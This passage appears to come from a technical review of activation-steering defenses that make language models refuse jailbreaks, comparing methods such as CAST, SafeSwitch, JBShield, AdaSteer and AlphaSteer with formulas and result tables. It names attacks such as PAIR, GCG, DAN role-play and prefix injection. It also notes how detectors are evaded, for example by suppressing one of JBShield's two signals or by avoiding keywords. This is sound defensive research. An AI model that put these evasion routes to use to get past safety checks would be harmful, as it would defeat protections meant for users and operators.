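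PAIR was a harder test because it adapts to the target's replies, making up to twenty attempts in this case. The table shows safety scores under PAIR for two limits on utility loss.

| Model | No defense | CAA, 10 points | CC-Delta, 10 points | CAA, 25 points | CC-Delta, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
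| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on every model at both limits, but with the 10-point limit most PAIR attacks still did harm. Screening the prompts with the Moderation API gave scores of 36 to 39, again higher than CC-Delta under that limit. With the 25-point limit, CC-Delta scored higher than the API on three of the models. This protection would make the model much less useful, because a 25-point drop in IFEval means the model often ignores what the user asked for.

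### What the feature selection contributes

Assogba and colleagues tested which steps matter by removing them individually and together on Llama-3.1-8B. When they compared whole prompts instead of only the request's tokens, MMLU scores fell sharply. When they kept the token matching but ranked features only by the size of their shift, the trade-off between safety and utility also became much worse. With both steps removed, the method achieved high safety scores only by making the model nearly useless. Working in the autoencoder's feature space was therefore not enough by itself.

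When Assogba and colleagues computed CAA's dense vector from only the request's matched tokens, increasing the vector's strength no longer improved safety. They suspect that the vector needs information from the wrapper's tokens. They ran this experiment only on the model where CC-Delta had its largest overall advantage over CAA, so the result may not hold for other models.

Effective protection usually took tens to hundreds of features, many with no obvious connection to harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top feature responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, the next has no clear pattern, and others in the top 25 have labels such as health-conscious drinks and Java classes. An auditor who read these labels would therefore learn little about what the edit does. All 25 features were weaker when the request was inside a jailbreak wrapper, and 19 were inactive. This suggests that jailbreaks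 work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

### Where CC-Delta can be used

CC-Delta requires an autoencoder trained on the model's hidden states at a suitable layer. Assogba and colleagues relied on public autoencoders and found only one for Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 19, so they could not try other layers. A company with a private model would have to train its own autoencoder. Choosing a good autoencoder is also difficult, because in a test of 13 autoencoders for Gemma models, neither the number of active features nor reconstruction accuracy reliably predicted how well steering worked.

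Training is also limited to wrappers that contain the harmful request word for word, apart from small differences at its edges. CC-Delta would learn nothing from a wrapper placed entirely after the request, because later tokens cannot affect the request's hidden states.

### The debate over autoencoder steering

Other researchers had found autoencoders to be poor tools for steering. The best-known results come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the benchmark combines them. Averaged over two Gemma-2 models, prompting scored 0.894, difference-of-means steering 0.239 and steering with autoencoder features 0.165.

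Assogba and colleagues reply that the earlier studies steered only a few features and may have trusted automatically generated labels too much. Wu and colleagues partly blame label quality for the low score in AxBench, but the criticism of labels doesn't apply to O'Brien and colleagues, who chose their feature by testing its effect on refusals. Their use of a single feature may still help explain the damage, because that feature had to be steered very strongly to produce the whole effect.

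Later work supports the view that feature selection matters. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) closed most of the gap in AxBench by choosing features for their influence on the model's output. The inputs that activate a feature did little to predict how well it would steer. Jørgensen and Hansen labeled features using tagged Stack Exchange posts and reached scores close to those of LoRA fine-tuning, though below prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

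Even a careful statistical ranking may miss good features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several methods and tasks, that selecting only the highest-scoring features is suboptimal. CC-Delta selects its features this way, so it may be possible to improve it.

The evidence on refusal is more mixed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with one well-chosen feature made Qwen3-4B refuse 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but refusals were less frequent on WildGuard. XSTest's harmful prompts are mostly direct, so one feature may be enough for plain requests but not for disguised ones. Steering with a randomly chosen feature nearly eliminated refusals, so a poor choice can make the model much less safe.

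Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, argue that some comparisons unfairly favor autoencoders. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, a sparse edit at one layer looked more efficient than a dense edit across all layers, but the dense edit did better when confined to the same layer. Most of their experiments weakened refusal. When they strengthened it, dense steering preserved the model's abilities better. Assogba and colleagues had already applied CAA at the same layer as CC-Delta, so this criticism does not explain their results on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the sparse method had almost no advantage in Assogba et al.'s results under the 10-point limit.

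*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that results may also be weak because boosting refusal leaves the features behind the harmful answer active. The method lets the unedited model begin its answer and finds the features that contributed most to those first words. It then generates the reply again with these features set to zero and refusal features boosted for the first few tokens. Because the features it sets to zero depend on the prompt, this edit cannot be reduced to one fixed vector.

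Ding and colleagues tested REINS on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with no chat training, using 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, such as planning a crowdfunding campaign. REINS raised refusals from 3.7% to 63.7% and reduced harmful replies from 90.3% to 26.3%. A version of O'Brien and colleagues' method left harmful replies at 65.0% and produced broken text 19.0% of the time. The comparison did not include CC-Delta. The CC-Delta tests used safety-trained models, which are an easier starting point than a model that rarely refuses.

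When it was always on, REINS also changed 26.4% of the model's outputs on prompts outside its target and lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. When a detector limited the edit to prompts it judged harmful, the changed outputs fell to 0.1% and the score recovered to 49.9%, while harmful replies rose only from 26.3% to 26.7%.

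## Detecting when to edit

A gate applies the edit only when a detector classifies the prompt as harmful. It is meant to avoid the over-refusal that strong always-on edits usually cause. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested the same edit with and without a gate on Falcon-Mamba-7B. Both versions cut the success rate of one attack from 98% to 5%. The model refused 86% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous without the gate and 12% with it, the same as with no defense. Tripwire's gate made a similar difference.

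Some detectors measure the similarity between a prompt's hidden state and a stored vector. Others pass the hidden state to a probe trained on labeled prompts, and still others compare it with the hidden states of safe prompts on the same topic.

### Conditional activation steering

In CAST, a condition vector c determines whether the system adds the refusal vector v:

h′ = h + f(s) × α × v

Here s is a similarity score, and f(s) is 1 if the score passes a threshold θ and 0 if it does not. To compute s, CAST projects the hidden state onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c, and takes the cosine similarity between h and this projection:

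p = ((c · h) / (c · c)) × c

s = (h · p) / (|h| × |p|)

For example, if h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), then p is (3, 0) and s = 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If CAST is set to edit when the score is above 0.5, it would add the refusal vector. A hidden state of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, so the score measures how much of h lies along c but not whether h points toward or away from c. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection before comparing it with h.

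To build a condition vector for harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and paired each with a random ordinary instruction. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and took the first principal component. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets, and for whether to edit above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, the search gave layer 7 and a rule to edit when s was below 0.048. Harmful prompts at that layer were less aligned with the condition vector than harmless ones, which does not matter as long as the two groups score differently.

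The refusal vector comes from different data. Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, which gave 10,000 pairs. In one pair, a request to explain dark matter is followed by "Sorry I can't" in one half and "Sure! Let me" in the other. Because both halves share the same instruction, the vector should represent refusal rather than the harmfulness of a request.

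"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful prompts, before → after CAST | Harmless prompts, before → after CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
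| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

With no edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought three weakly protected models up to the level of a well-protected one. However, the harmless training prompts also came from Alpaca, so this was an easy test of false alarms. The harmful prompts were not disguised the way jailbreak prompts often are, so the results provide little evidence of whether the gate recognizes an attack.

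CAST can also enforce narrower rules. For example, an operator can build separate condition vectors for hate speech and legal advice, and refuse a prompt that matches either. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one category, which could suit a health assistant. This worked even for types of prompt that were missing from the training data. It worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, because hate speech differs more from the other categories.

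### Helping with harmless prompts as well

A detector can also be used to reduce over-refusal. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *SCANS*, push the model toward refusal if a prompt looks harmful and away from refusal if it does not:

h′ = h + σ × α × v

Here v is the difference of means from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, and σ is either 1 or −1. SCANS therefore edits every prompt, and the detector only determines the direction of the edit.

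The detector appends a word such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the hidden state changes between the end of the prompt and the end of the added word. It compares this change with the average change for known harmful prompts, using cosine similarity over several layers. If the similarity is below a threshold, σ is −1. The added word helps because some models represent harmless prompts that contain alarming words much as they represent harmful prompts, but agreeing to a harmful request should change the hidden state differently from agreeing to a harmless one.

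On Llama-2-7B, SCANS cut refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 58.0% to 9.2%, but refusals of its harmful questions also fell, from 100% to 93.5%. This points to a risk of steering both toward and away from refusal. If the detector mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, SCANS makes the model less likely to refuse than it would be with no defense. On Vicuna-7B, which has had less safety training, refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 20.8% to 5.6%, while refusals on a separate set of 100 harmful questions rose from 76% to 98%.

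Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, also try to help with harmless prompts, but edit only when their detector fires. For each prompt, the system writes three safe variants on the same topic, such as an analysis of the risks, an explanation of a refusal and a request for a lawful alternative. It runs the model on all of them and measures how far the original prompt has drifted from the variants. One of its measures is the gap

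δ = |position of the prompt − average position of the variants|

where each position is a coordinate along a safety direction. If the variants lie at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the prompt at −0.1, δ is 0.7. For Llama-3-8B, 95% of the reference examples had a gap below about 0.42, so this prompt would stand out. The detector combines δ with two similar measures and with rules that look for suspicious wording.

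NeuroArmor then sends a flagged prompt down one of two routes. The refusal route moves the hidden state toward the safety direction or toward the average of the safe variants. The "helpful recovery" route handles prompts that look suspicious but seem harmless, and steers the model toward a harmless reading.

On Llama-3-8B, NeuroArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41.6% to 1.6% over 2,416 attack prompts. It also reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 30.3% to 22.1%. Most of that reduction came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless prompts, where refusals fell from 65.4% to 47.8%. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to stop, and 13.8% of them succeeded. When Lin and colleagues applied the edit without its detector and routing, it blocked every attack and every harmless prompt.

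Some of this performance may come from matching keywords. For 82% of the test prompts, the system had no stored variants and built them from templates. It chose the templates by searching the prompt for words such as "malware", "bomb" and "base64" (an encoding used in the test attacks). A harmful prompt that avoids the listed words gets the templates meant for harmless prompts.

The choice of layer also affects the results. The main results come from editing the last layer. Editing the second-to-last layer instead let 10.3% of attacks through but refused only 6.0% of harmless prompts, a setting that many operators might prefer.

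### Predicting whether the model will comply

A model does not need an edit to refuse a harmful request that it would have refused anyway. SafeSwitch, which Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, developed, therefore uses two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply:

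P(harmful reply) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance)

SafeSwitch intervenes when the product of the two probabilities is above 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.27, and SafeSwitch does not intervene. If the second probability is 0.8 instead, the product is 0.72, and it does.

SafeSwitch then adds a separately trained set of weights, called a refusal head, to the model's last step, which converts the final hidden state into token scores. It does not shift the hidden state itself. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on GPT-4 refusals that explain why the request is a problem.

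The table compares the gated version with one that always uses the refusal head. It shows the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each version answered, and each version's score on harmless requests that sound harmful (higher is better).

| Model | Harmful answered, no defense | Gated | Always-on | Harmless score, no defense | Gated | Always-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 73.5 | 62.5 | 36.5 |
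| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 70.5 | 61.5 | 40.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 74.0 | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 7.6% | 0.8% | 79.0 | 55.5 | 2.0 |

The gate kept most of the protection and prevented the worst over-refusal, but the harmless scores still fell by 9 to 23.5 points. The probes falsely flagged questions about historical events and about games or films that involve crime. They also missed harmful questions placed among harmless ones, a trick a jailbreak could easily use.

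The refusal head's performance also depends on its training data, which came from SORRY-Bench and one other benchmark. When Han and colleagues trained the head only on the other benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.6% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 6.6% when they used both.

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) also require two signals, but they look for the jailbreak itself. They pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the hidden states in each pair, and take the main direction of the differences as the "toxic concept". Comparing jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts in the same way gives the "jailbreak concept". When they converted these directions into token scores, the jailbreak concept often matched words of agreement such as "sure" and "yes".

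For each new prompt, JBShield measures how strongly it activates both concepts. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe the rule as an AND-gate:

flag the prompt if toxic score > θ₁ and jailbreak score > θ₂

A plain harmful request should pass only the first threshold, so JBShield does not edit it and relies on the model to refuse. For a flagged prompt, the edit strengthens the toxic concept to make the harm easier for the model to detect, and weakens the jailbreak concept to undo the effect of the attack.

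Zhang and colleagues report that JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five open models, using only 30 jailbreak prompts for calibration. But Derya and Sunar point out that JBShield learns a separate jailbreak direction for each type of attack, so it assumes the defender knows which type to expect. Because JBShield requires both signals, an attacker can also evade it by suppressing just one, a weakness Derya and Sunar later exploited.

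### A gate on a model without attention

Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new one. Unlike the other models in this section so far, it does not use attention.

Bosco and Srinivasan's gate for this model uses a logistic-regression probe that reads the output of one layer before the model adds it to the hidden state. If the probe judges the prompt harmful, the system adds a refusal direction at several layers throughout the reply. They tested it on 200 harmful prompts for each of three attacks:

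| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, gated |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection, which gets the reply to open with agreement | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

The results depended on where Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the refusal direction, not on where they added it. When they estimated it from the layers' new output, 6% of prefix-injection attacks succeeded in a smaller test. When they estimated it from the accumulated hidden state, the generated text became incoherent and the judge counted every attack as successful. CAST, which uses the accumulated hidden state, had the same problem on this model.

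The gate also reduced the ASR of prefix-injection attacks on two attention-based models, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 25% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Zamba2-7B, which combines both designs, the ASR fell from 31.7% to 0% or 5%, depending on where the gate acted. The effect was weakest on RWKV-6, another model without attention, where the ASR fell from 47.5% to 27.5% in a test of only 40 prompts. These results suggest that neither detecting harm nor steering toward refusal depends on attention, though the defense works much better on some models than on others.

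### Missed attacks and false alarms

A simple disguise can let an attack slip past the detector and reach the undefended model. On RWKV-6, the detector flagged every plain harmful prompt, but it flagged none when Bosco and Srinivasan put the same prompts inside a well-known role-play template called DAN ("Do Anything Now").

If the detector learns the style of jailbreaks instead of harmful content, it can raise false alarms, which trigger the full edit for harmless users. Detectors trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zamba2-7B. Adding harmless prompts in such templates to the training data fixed this, except at one of the two places tested in Zamba2.

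Even a rare false alarm can matter because most users are not attackers. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its gate catches 95% of attacks and misfires on 2% of harmless prompts:

| | Prompts | Edited | Not edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The gate edits 20,930 prompts, and about 95% of them are harmless. For attacks to make up half of the edited prompts, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss more attacks.

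Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.94 for JBShield's detector. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, so it depends on how common attacks are in the test. The gate in the example would have an F1 of 0.96 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but 0.09 on the service's traffic.

### One decision per prompt or one per token

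Bosco and Srinivasan's gate checks the prompt once and keeps the edit on or off for the whole reply. They rejected checking every token because the detector also classifies the tokens generated after a harmful prompt as harmful, so the gate would keep triggering and push replies toward refusal.

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 300-token reply would have a 26% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Checks on neighboring tokens are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a gate that runs at every token still needs a much lower error rate per check than one that runs once per reply.

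CAST can trigger on generated text as well as on the prompt, so unlike a single check, it can respond if a reply becomes harmful partway through. Once triggered, it adds the refusal vector at every later step.

SafeSwitch waits until the model has generated three tokens before predicting whether it will comply. Using these tokens raised the combined F1 of the probes on Llama-3.1-8B from above 85% to above 90%. But they made the harmful-request probe less accurate, so SafeSwitch runs that probe before the reply starts. Waiting for five tokens gave little or no further benefit.

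### Whether to edit or simply refuse

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the system could skip the edit and return a fixed refusal without generating anything. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) does this, using a classifier that reads the last token's hidden state at one layer. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 0% for eight attacks and 0.74% for a ninth. These figures don't measure false alarms, since a system that refused every prompt would also score 0%.

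Bosco and Srinivasan compared a gated edit with a fixed refusal, using the same detector for both. Both stopped every attack tested. On OR-Bench-Hard, the undefended model refused 32.5% of the harmless prompts, the gated edit 46.3% and the fixed refusal 47.5%. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of these prompts, and the edited model refused 94% of the ones it flagged, so editing instead of refusing helped very few users. They conclude that their gate adds no defensive strength of its own.

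An edit can also fail to stop an attack that a fixed refusal would have stopped. With role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba, the edited model often began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful instructions anyway. The always-on and gated versions both had a 30% ASR, which suggests that these attacks succeeded because the edit was ineffective rather than because the detector missed them. On Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, the detector flagged every jailbreak in the test, but no strength of edit made the model refuse before its text broke down, because it had hardly any refusal behavior to strengthen.

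One argument for changing the model's behavior is that it can produce a better refusal. Zhang and colleagues criticize fixed refusals and want the model to write a safe reply that fits the request. Han and colleagues found that SafeSwitch raised the share of refusals that included an explanation from 33% to 70% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 80% on Yi-1.5-9B. On the other two models, the share was already about 95%. But SafeSwitch learned to explain its refusals from examples by GPT-4, so these results do not show that adding a refusal direction alone would have the same effect. An operator could also ask a second model to explain the refusal.

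NeuroArmor's results suggest that, for attack prompts, editing adds little over returning a fixed refusal message. Lin and colleagues sorted all 2,416 replies from Llama-3-8B by hand and found that with editing, harmful answers fell from 579 to 24 and refusals rose from 1,005 to 2,003, while safe answers hardly changed, from 326 to 325.

The case for editing is stronger for harmless prompts. A fixed refusal can only make a model refuse more prompts, whereas SCANS and NeuroArmor made their models answer harmless questions that they had previously refused. This improvement clearly comes from steering away from refusal in SCANS, but its cause is less certain in NeuroArmor because no ablation removes only the helpful recovery route.

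## Letting the prompt set the size of the edit

A gate applies either the whole edit or none of it, even when the detector is unsure. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, both from 2025, instead calculate the size of the edit from the prompt's hidden state. The aim is to push the model strongly toward refusal on an attack and very little on a harmless question, without using a threshold.

### How AdaSteer measures a prompt

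Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the developers of LED and Tripwire, start with three averages of last-token hidden states: one for harmful prompts that the model refuses, one for harmful prompts that it answers, and one for harmless prompts that it answers. Calling the second average m, they compute two directions:

r = (mean, refused harmful prompts) − m

d = (mean, answered harmless prompts) − m

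The paper calls r the rejection direction and d the harmfulness direction, although d points toward harmless prompts. The model answers both groups of prompts used to compute d, so d should reflect how harmful a prompt is rather than whether the model refuses it.

AdaSteer then gives each new prompt two position scores:

p = (h − m) · r

q = (h − m) · d

A low p means that the hidden state lies far from refusal, and a high q means that it lies toward the harmless side. Each score sets one coefficient:

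α_r = w_r × p + b_r

α_c = w_c × q + b_c

The first coefficient controls a push toward refusal, and the second controls a push toward compliance. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues tried edits of different strengths on harmful prompts that the model had answered, and recorded the strength that made it refuse each one. The strength needed rose almost linearly with the prompt's distance from refusal. For the second line, they took harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused and recorded how strong a push toward compliance made it answer. They then adjusted both lines on a validation set that included four role-play jailbreak templates.

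Both formulas are straight lines, although the paper calls the fit logistic regression. AdaSteer cuts the coefficients off at fixed limits because extreme values can break the model's output, whereas logistic regression would pass the result through a curve that levels off at 0 and 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, w_r is −0.02, b_r is −1.2, and the limits for α_r are 0.08 and 0.22. A prompt with p = −70 gets −0.02 × −70 − 1.2 = 0.2. A prompt with p = −40, about the average for XSTest's harmless questions, would get −0.4, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. So harmless prompts on this model always get some push toward refusal, which the second coefficient has to cancel.

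### Two scores but one push

The full edit is

h′ = h + α_r × r + α_c × v

where the paper's equation 9 defines the second steering vector as v = r rᵀ d. The product rᵀ d is the dot product of r and d, which is a single number. Calling it k gives v = k × r, so the edit simplifies to

h′ = h + (α_r + k × α_c) × r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and d is (−0.5, 2), then k is −0.5 and v is (−0.5, 0). The second entry of d affects the score q but not the direction of the edit. With α_r = 0.2 and α_c = 0.3, the net push is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 times r. AdaSteer measures the prompt along two directions but moves the hidden state only along r.

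Because v already lies along r, replacing it with a reversed copy of r, as Zhao and colleagues did in one ablation, can change only the size of the edit at any one layer. They concluded that simply inverting the rejection vector was suboptimal, but neither version did consistently better. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reversed vector stopped fewer attacks than the standard version (87.4% compared with 91.7%). On Gemma-2-9B, it stopped more (91.4% compared with 85.9%) and caused less over-refusal, though its win rate on ordinary questions was about two points lower.

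The harmfulness score is also less reliable than the paper's "Harmfulness Law" implies. Under this law, harmless prompts have higher values of q than jailbreaks. That was true on Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmless sets averaged between 6 and 18 and every jailbreak family was below −12. On Qwen2.5-7B the order was mostly reversed, with harmless sets between 37 and 43 and jailbreaks between 40 and 55. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this model does not separate the two clearly, and credit tuning on the validation set for AdaSteer's good results there. The tuned slope w_c is negative on Qwen and positive on Llama, so an operator would have to refit the rule for each model.

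### AdaSteer's results

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on seven attacks: the AIM role-play template, AutoDAN, GCG, ciphers, requests in rare languages, encodings such as Base64, and ReNeLLM, which hides the request in a task such as editing code. They averaged compliance over XSTest and OKTest, a similar set of harmless questions.

| Model | DSR, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Win rate after |
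|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% → 91.86% | 94.4% → 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 91.71% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 85.86% | 86.3% → 92.8% | 48.3% |

The paper gives 38.14% as the average for undefended Llama, but its seven individual figures average 44.6%, so the improvement on that model is somewhat smaller than the paper reports.

On Llama and Gemma, the edited models answered more harmless questions than the originals did. An edit that only pushed toward refusal could not achieve this. On Llama, the push toward compliance explains the gain. When Zhao and colleagues removed it, compliance fell to 74.4%, while the DSR hardly changed, at 91.6%. Removing the push toward refusal instead lowered the DSR to 39.6%. On Gemma, compliance without the push toward compliance was still 90.2%, above the original model's 86.3%. This is probably because α_r can be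 negative on Gemma. It averaged slightly below zero on the harmless test sets, so it moved those prompts away from refusal by itself.

AdaSteer found its directions using only 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 5 for Gemma, along with equal numbers of the other two kinds. Averages over so few prompts could shift noticeably with a different sample, and the paper does not report how much the results vary. AdaSteer also did worse on a smaller model. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached a DSR of 80.3% and stopped only 48% of ReNeLLM attacks, compared with 93.7% and 98% on the 14-billion-parameter version.

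### How AlphaSteer builds its edit

In AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues multiply the hidden state by a table of learned weights, the matrix Δ, and add the result:

h′ = h + α × Δh

Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The method computes r much as AdaSteer does, from harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers, and builds a separate Δ for each edited layer.

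The first requirement relies on the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of vectors at right angles to all of them. If x is in the null space, then x · h = 0 for every harmless activation h in the sample. To find these vectors, Sheng and colleagues put the harmless activations in the columns of a matrix H_b and compute C = H_b H_bᵀ. For any vector x,

xᵀ C x = the sum of (x · h)² over all the harmless activations

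A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so x is in the null space exactly when this expression is zero. A standard decomposition splits C into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. The eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero span the null space. Placing them in the columns of a matrix U gives the projection matrix

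P = U Uᵀ

Multiplying a hidden state by P keeps the part that lies in the null space and removes the rest. A harmless activation h in the sample has no part in the null space, so Ph = 0. Sheng and colleagues then set Δ = DP, so the edit to h is DPh = 0 for any D.

This leaves D free to meet the second requirement. With the harmful activations in the columns of H_m, and R a matrix of the same width in which every column is r, they minimize

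‖D P H_m − R‖² + λ‖D P‖²

The first term measures how far the edits for harmful prompts are from r. The second discourages large weights, and λ, which Sheng and colleagues set to 10, controls the balance. Writing X for P H_m and setting the derivative to zero gives

D (X Xᵀ + λP) = R Xᵀ

D = R Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ means the pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because P removes some directions completely. The solution takes one calculation per layer instead of gradual training.

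### An example with three dimensions

Suppose the sampled harmless activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Together they span the first two axes, so the null space is the third axis, and P keeps only the third component. Suppose also that plain harmful prompts have a third component of 4, that r is (−1, 0, 2), and that λ is small enough to ignore. Then Δh is the third component divided by 4, times r:

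| Prompt | Hidden state | Δh |
|---|---|---|
| New harmless question | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Plain harmful request | (1, 2, 4) | (−1, 0, 2) |
| Disguised attack | (2, 2, 1) | (−0.25, 0, 0.5) |
| Prompt on the opposite side | (2, 1, −2) | (0.5, 0, −1) |

The new harmless question gets no edit although it was not in the sample, because its hidden state lies in the plane that the samples span. The disguised attack has a quarter of the usual third component, so it gets a quarter of the push. To give it the full push, the operator would have to quadruple α. The last prompt has a negative third component, so the edit moves it away from refusal. AlphaSteer has no lower limit that would prevent this.

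The real matrix is also simpler than it looks. Every column of R is the same vector r, so D is r multiplied by a single row of weights, and the same is true of Δ. The edit can therefore be written as

h′ = h + α × (w · h) × r

where w is one list of weights, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Like AdaSteer, AlphaSteer moves the hidden state along one refusal direction by an amount that depends on a weighted sum of its entries. In effect, w is a graded detector that should return about 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Its main innovation is the way it chooses these weights, since the null-space condition keeps the score near zero on the harmless prompts in the sample.

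### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues built the null space from about 14,000 harmless prompts and fitted D on 2,000 harmful ones, half of them from a public collection of jailbreaks. They excluded the attack families used in the tests. Those families were the same as AdaSteer's, except that PAIR replaced the rare-language attack.

As an ablation, they also added the raw vector r to every prompt. The table compares both edits with the undefended model. GSM8K, the arithmetic test, used a sample of 100 questions.

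| Model | Edit | DSR | XSTest compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.00% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.93% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 20.57% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raw vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.29% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 24.69% | 82.0% | 79% |
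| Gemma-2-9B | Raw vector | 99.37% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.20% | 79.2% | 79% |

The raw vector blocked every attack on Llama but left the model answering only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions. AlphaSteer pushes in the same direction, so its much better results on harmless prompts must come from how it sets the size of the push. It kept most of the protection, and its win rate on ordinary questions was 48% to 49% on all three models. (The seven attack figures for Llama average 92.7%, slightly above the 91.93% that the paper prints.)

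These scores do not show whether AlphaSteer defends better than AdaSteer, because the two papers report different baselines. Undefended Qwen2.5-7B resisted the AIM template 92% of the time in one paper and 25% in the other, even though the papers share several authors and most of their attacks.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. Sheng and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o, checks whether a reply is a refusal. On undefended Llama, it counted every cipher attack as a success, while a second judge, Llama Guard, rated every reply to the same attacks as safe. Under Llama Guard, the average DSR rose from 71.0% to 99.3%, a gain of 28 percentage points, compared with 44 under GPT-4o. Sheng and colleagues argue that Llama Guard misses compliant replies. But a garbled answer to a cipher may be useless to an attacker even though it isn't a refusal, so counting refusals may overstate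 how dangerous the undefended model was.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof that AlphaSteer leaves the activations of harmless prompts unchanged has two gaps. First, the null space is only approximate. The harmless sample has about 14,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, so it probably varies at least a little in every direction, which would leave no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero, so the edit can slightly change even the sampled prompts' activations.

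Choosing that percentage still involves a trade-off between safety and usefulness. When the group treated only 10% of the eigenvalues as zero on Llama, the DSR was 81.8% and the average score on four tests of usefulness was 67.4%, about the same as without an edit. At 99%, the DSR rose to 98.8%, but the average score fell to 42.1%. Results at 30% and 60% were nearly the same, so the percentage does not need to be precise.

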